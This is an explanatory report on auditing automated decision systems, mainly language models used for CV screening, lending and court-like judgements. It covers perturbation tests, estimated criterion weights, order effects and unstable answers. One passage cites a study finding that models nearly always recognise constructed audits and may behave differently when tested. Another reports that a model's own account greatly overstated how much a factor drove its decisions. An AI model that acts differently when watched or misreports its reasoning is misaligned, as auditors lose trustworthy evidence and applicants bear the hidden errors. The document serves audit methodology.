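The council refused to release the source code, and two lower courts upheld its decision in 2021 and 2024. The second court accepted expert evidence that publishing the code would help attackers reach tax and social security data. It also reasoned that courts could still review the legality of each decision, whatever software the ministry used. But people can hardly challenge a rejection if they don't know that the program overlooked their grounds for the discount. Civio had complained that applicants got too little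 information about why they were rejected.

In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio, holding that access to public information is a right people can enforce against public authorities (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia 1119/2025*, 2025, summary). Civio had also asked, as a fallback, for only the lines of code that make the decision, to check them against the parameters in the law. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says that the ruling gives it the complete code and will allow it to look for further errors. The code of a program like BOSCO contains every rule, including combinations nobody thought to test, but a trained model's code would not help in the same way.

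### Removing required qualifications

Employers can now give a language model a job description and a CV and ask whether to shortlist the applicant. The written criteria are then part of the prompt. There may be no record of past decisions to study, but anyone with access to the model can change the CV and ask again.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models this way on 14 jobs in India. For each job, they had another model write a CV containing only the required qualifications. They then removed one, two or three of these, or added one, two or three preferred qualifications, in every possible combination. This gave 15 CVs per job, and each model judged every CV 20 times.

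The next table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model's judgement became less favourable after the removals. For yes-or-no answers, this means the model shortlisted the CV less often.

| Model | Yes or no, one removed | Yes or no, three removed | Score out of 100, one removed | Score out of 100, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
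| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

The scores nearly always fell, but the decisions often stayed the same. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from the CV, yet the model still shortlisted it every time. The model responded to the missing qualifications but didn't enforce them as requirements, and an auditor would have to look at both scores and decisions to see this. Even the best results in the table don't show that a model enforces its requirements, because any fall in score counts, however small.

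Adding preferred qualifications to a CV seldom made the models shortlist it more often. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a model that already shortlists a CV every time can't do so more often.

Some failures may come from misreading the CV. When Roy and colleagues asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing required qualifications after three removals, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%. An employer could fix a reading problem by checking qualifications separately, but would need a different fix for a model that detects a missing qualification and shortlists the applicant anyway.

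The models also gave the requirements unequal weight. For the software engineer, removing database skills from the CV lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by about 20 points, while removing automated testing lowered it by about four. Removing automated testing raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by two points. If every qualification is required, an applicant who lacks any one should fail.

These tests depend on the auditor knowing the right answer. Roy and colleagues asked 15 specialists to compare original and edited CVs, and about 80% of their 186 judgements matched the expected direction. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) also used constructed CVs with a known order of merit. Many models didn't consistently choose the better candidate, and models didn't reliably decline to choose between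 equally qualified ones.

### Estimating a weight for each criterion

If the auditor varies all the criteria independently, a regression can estimate the weight of each one from the model's answers. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model used on the freelance marketplace they studied. They adapted the method from labour economists, who send invented CVs to real employers. The cost of human readers limits such studies, but Hoffmann and colleagues could test every combination of the attribute values they chose.

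They paired 10,800 invented profiles of software developers with 16 project briefs and asked the model to rate each of the 172,800 pairs on a 10-point scale. These are some of the effects of changing one attribute of a strong profile that matched the brief:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of the required five | −2.25 |
| No completed projects, rating or badge on the marketplace | −1.2 |
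| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Nine years of experience instead of five | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

The model deducted heavily for less than the minimum five years of experience, but it didn't exclude developers who fell short. Scores dropped sharply below five years and gained almost nothing above it. Because the model added up penalties, a developer below the minimum could still outrank one who met it. A developer with five years of experience, no marketplace record, very different skills and the wrong working preference would lose about 2.4 points. A developer with one year of experience who matched the brief in every other way would lose 2.25 points and rank slightly higher.

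The model also used unstated criteria. The briefs did not require a marketplace record, yet developers without one received the second-largest penalty. The model also marked down developers who charged less than the client had offered, and one of its explanations was that a low rate may indicate limited experience.

### Why a weighted sum may fit too well

In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, a weighted sum of the attributes had an R² of 0.90, and a random forest did only slightly better, at 0.93. They conclude that the model behaves "as if" it applies a weighted sum, without assuming that it calculates one.

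The same distinction applies to people. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, trace the method to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model" of 1952 and to later work by Kenneth Hammond and colleagues. The model describes an expert's judgement as

judgement = constant + weight₁ × cue₁ + weight₂ × cue₂ + …,

where a cue is a piece of information available to the expert, such as a patient's symptom. Researchers estimate the weights from the expert's decisions, which they call policy capturing. They can then compare these weights with how well each cue predicts the outcome, or with the weights in a written guideline or the expert's own account.

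Researchers were comparing written policies with estimated ones long before language models. Weller and Barkett cite a 2003 study by Smith, Gilhooly and Walker, which compared guidelines for treating depression with individual practitioners' prescribing decisions and found that the practitioners weighted cues differently from the guidelines. They also cite a 2008 review by Karelaia and Hogarth, which found that people systematically give cues different weights from those that would best predict the outcome.

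A good fit doesn't show that the expert or model adds up weighted cues, because a weighted sum can closely imitate other rules. Suppose a program multiplies two marks, each from 1 to 5, and an auditor submits every combination once. The best weighted sum is

3 × first mark + 3 × second mark − 9,

and its R² is exactly 0.90, the same as in the hiring experiment. The formula gives 9 to an applicant with marks of 5 and 1, and 9 to an applicant with two 3s. The program gives them 5 and 9. An auditor who reported the weighted sum would tell applicants that a strong mark fully makes up for a weak one, which is wrong.

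The remedy is to submit applications, such as these two, for which the two explanations predict different results. A high overall R² can't replace this test, because an explanation can fit well overall and still be wrong about such cases, just as a surrogate with high overall fidelity can miss a rare rule.

### Comparing estimated weights with stated ones

Weller and Barkett used policy capturing to compare language models with organisations' past decisions. They took 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial and described each case using 45 yes-or-no facts. They then estimated how much weight the court and ten language models gave to each fact in their decisions.

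The measure of agreement, cosine similarity, is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. When the prompt included a description of the court's past weights, the lowest-scoring model's score rose to about 0.70.

High similarity can still hide an important difference. If a foundation's rules give marks twice the weight of service, and a model gives service twice the weight of marks, the cosine similarity is

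(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8.

An auditor should therefore publish the weights themselves, particularly for a short list of criteria.

Weller and Barkett repeated the comparison on German consumer credit decisions, using five of the models. The similarity between the models' weights and the lender's past weights was between −0.25 and 0.06. Describing the lender's weights in the prompt roughly doubled the models' average relative weight on the applicant's checking account, from 0.18 to 0.35. But four models relied less than before on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, and the fifth showed no change, although the lender had given this some weight. An organisation therefore can't assume that a model will adopt weights just because they are in the prompt.

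The models' own accounts could not replace measurement, because they could greatly overstate how much a factor affected decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but its estimated relative weight on that factor was only 0.15 before it received the lender's weights and 0.03 afterwards.

This comparison used existing records, so correlated attributes may have distorted the estimated weights. It also compared labels for single cases with average weights across many cases, which measure different things. A more direct test would avoid both problems by resubmitting each credit application with only foreign-worker status changed and counting how often the decision changes. The comparison also relied on the lender's past weights, which are not its written policy.

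### The order of the options

A model may choose an applicant because of their place in the list. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five language models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. One person came from a country classed as Global North and the other from one classed as Global South. The models considered 2,560 pairs of countries in both orders.

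AlDahoul and colleagues had first tried single requests, but every model approved every one, so the answers showed no preferences. The researchers found large differences when they made the models choose. The first two columns of figures are medians over combinations of resource and academic rank, and the last is the overall average.

| Model | Chose Global South, listed second | Chose Global South, listed first | Average of both orders |
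|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% | 14.9% |

An auditor who used only one order could report, depending on which one, that Llama almost never chose people from the Global South or that it had hardly any preference. Averaging the two orders gives a fairer estimate of the preference, but a real applicant appears in only one position, so the auditor should report the effect of order as a separate problem.

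The position that helps an applicant may vary between systems. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment, being first was an advantage. In Roy and colleagues' comparisons of two CVs, all four models chose the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Putting the same group first every time can't correct for this, so an employer should test both orders and send cases to a person when the results differ.

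AlDahoul and colleagues also used their comparisons to separate region from income, which they could do because their list of Global South countries included rich ones such as Qatar and Singapore. The three larger models strongly favoured people from poor countries but showed little or no preference for the Global South when both countries had the same income, so their apparent regional preference mostly reflected income.

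Refusals can distort such results if the auditor discards them. Claude declined to choose in 5.7% of cases when the Global North applicant came first, but in only 1.0% when the order was reversed. If refusals are counted as not choosing the Global South applicant, the average rate at which Claude chose that applicant falls from 80.5% to 78.2%. The difference is small here, but a model that declines to judge mostly weak or unusual applications could look much fairer than it is.

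### Unstable answers

Submitting the same application repeatedly measures randomness, but not sensitivity to irrelevant changes. Hoffmann and colleagues scored every pair three times, and only 2.48% of the pairs received different scores. Gemma gave highly consistent answers when AlDahoul and colleagues repeated identical prompts, but changing the order changed its choices substantially.

The wording of a CV can have a similar effect. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested whether systems changed their decisions when the presentation changed but the applicant's competence did not. Simple word-matching programs changed their decisions in only 4–5% of cases, but they were worse at recognising competence. The language model that best distinguished strong from weak applicants changed its decisions much more often. An auditor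 therefore has to measure both how stable a system's decisions are and how well it recognises competence.

A single pair of applications is poor evidence when a model's answers are unstable. After Roy and colleagues removed two requirements from one CV, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. The cut-off that best matched the model's yes-or-no decisions was 73, so the name could have decided the outcome. The surnames belong to different caste categories, but across the whole experiment they found no significant link between surname category and score. They also picked this example after seeing the results. The example shows that an irrelevant change can greatly alter a score, but not that the model consistently favours one caste.

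### Unrealistic applications and untested values

Changing one fact can create an impossible applicant, just as shuffling can. If an auditor makes a researcher's doctorate recent but leaves completed doctoral supervisions on the CV, the score may fall because of the contradiction rather than the reduced seniority. The auditor can remove the supervisions too, but then the test no longer isolates one criterion. Making small edits to real applications usually produces fewer implausible applications than inventing every combination of facts, and specialists can mark any that remain before the auditor sees the scores.

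Language models may also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models nearly always recognised openly constructed audits. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, the results may not apply to real applicants. An auditor can reduce this risk by using the organisation's normal prompt and mixing test cases in with real ones, if the organisation agrees and ensures that no real applicant loses a place because of a test case.

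After correcting for the number of tests, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effect of demographic group in any of their 36 planned comparisons. They also planted disparities of known size, and their measurements tracked those sizes. Auditors testing a model against written criteria could run a similar check by adding a known fault, such as a pass mark five points too low, to a copy of the selection system and confirming that their test applications reveal it.

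Some criteria have no exact right answer to test against. For example, nobody can say how many points a slightly more original research proposal should gain. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that criteria put into words left a substantial part of peer reviewers' predictable preferences unexplained. The auditor can still check that making a proposal clearly better doesn't lower its score.

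Results may also fail to hold between the tested values. Hoffmann and colleagues tried one, five and nine years of experience, so their experiment doesn't show what happens at four. A developer with four years would lose about 0.56 points if the penalty shrinks evenly between one year and five, but 2.25 if the model applies the minimum strictly. Testing four years as well as five would distinguish these possibilities.

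An audit result applies to the whole system that the auditor tested, including the model, the prompt and the form of the answer. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked their model to rank profiles side by side instead of scoring them separately, skills and demographic characteristics counted for more. An employer who changes any part of the system should therefore run the test applications again before relying on the earlier audit.
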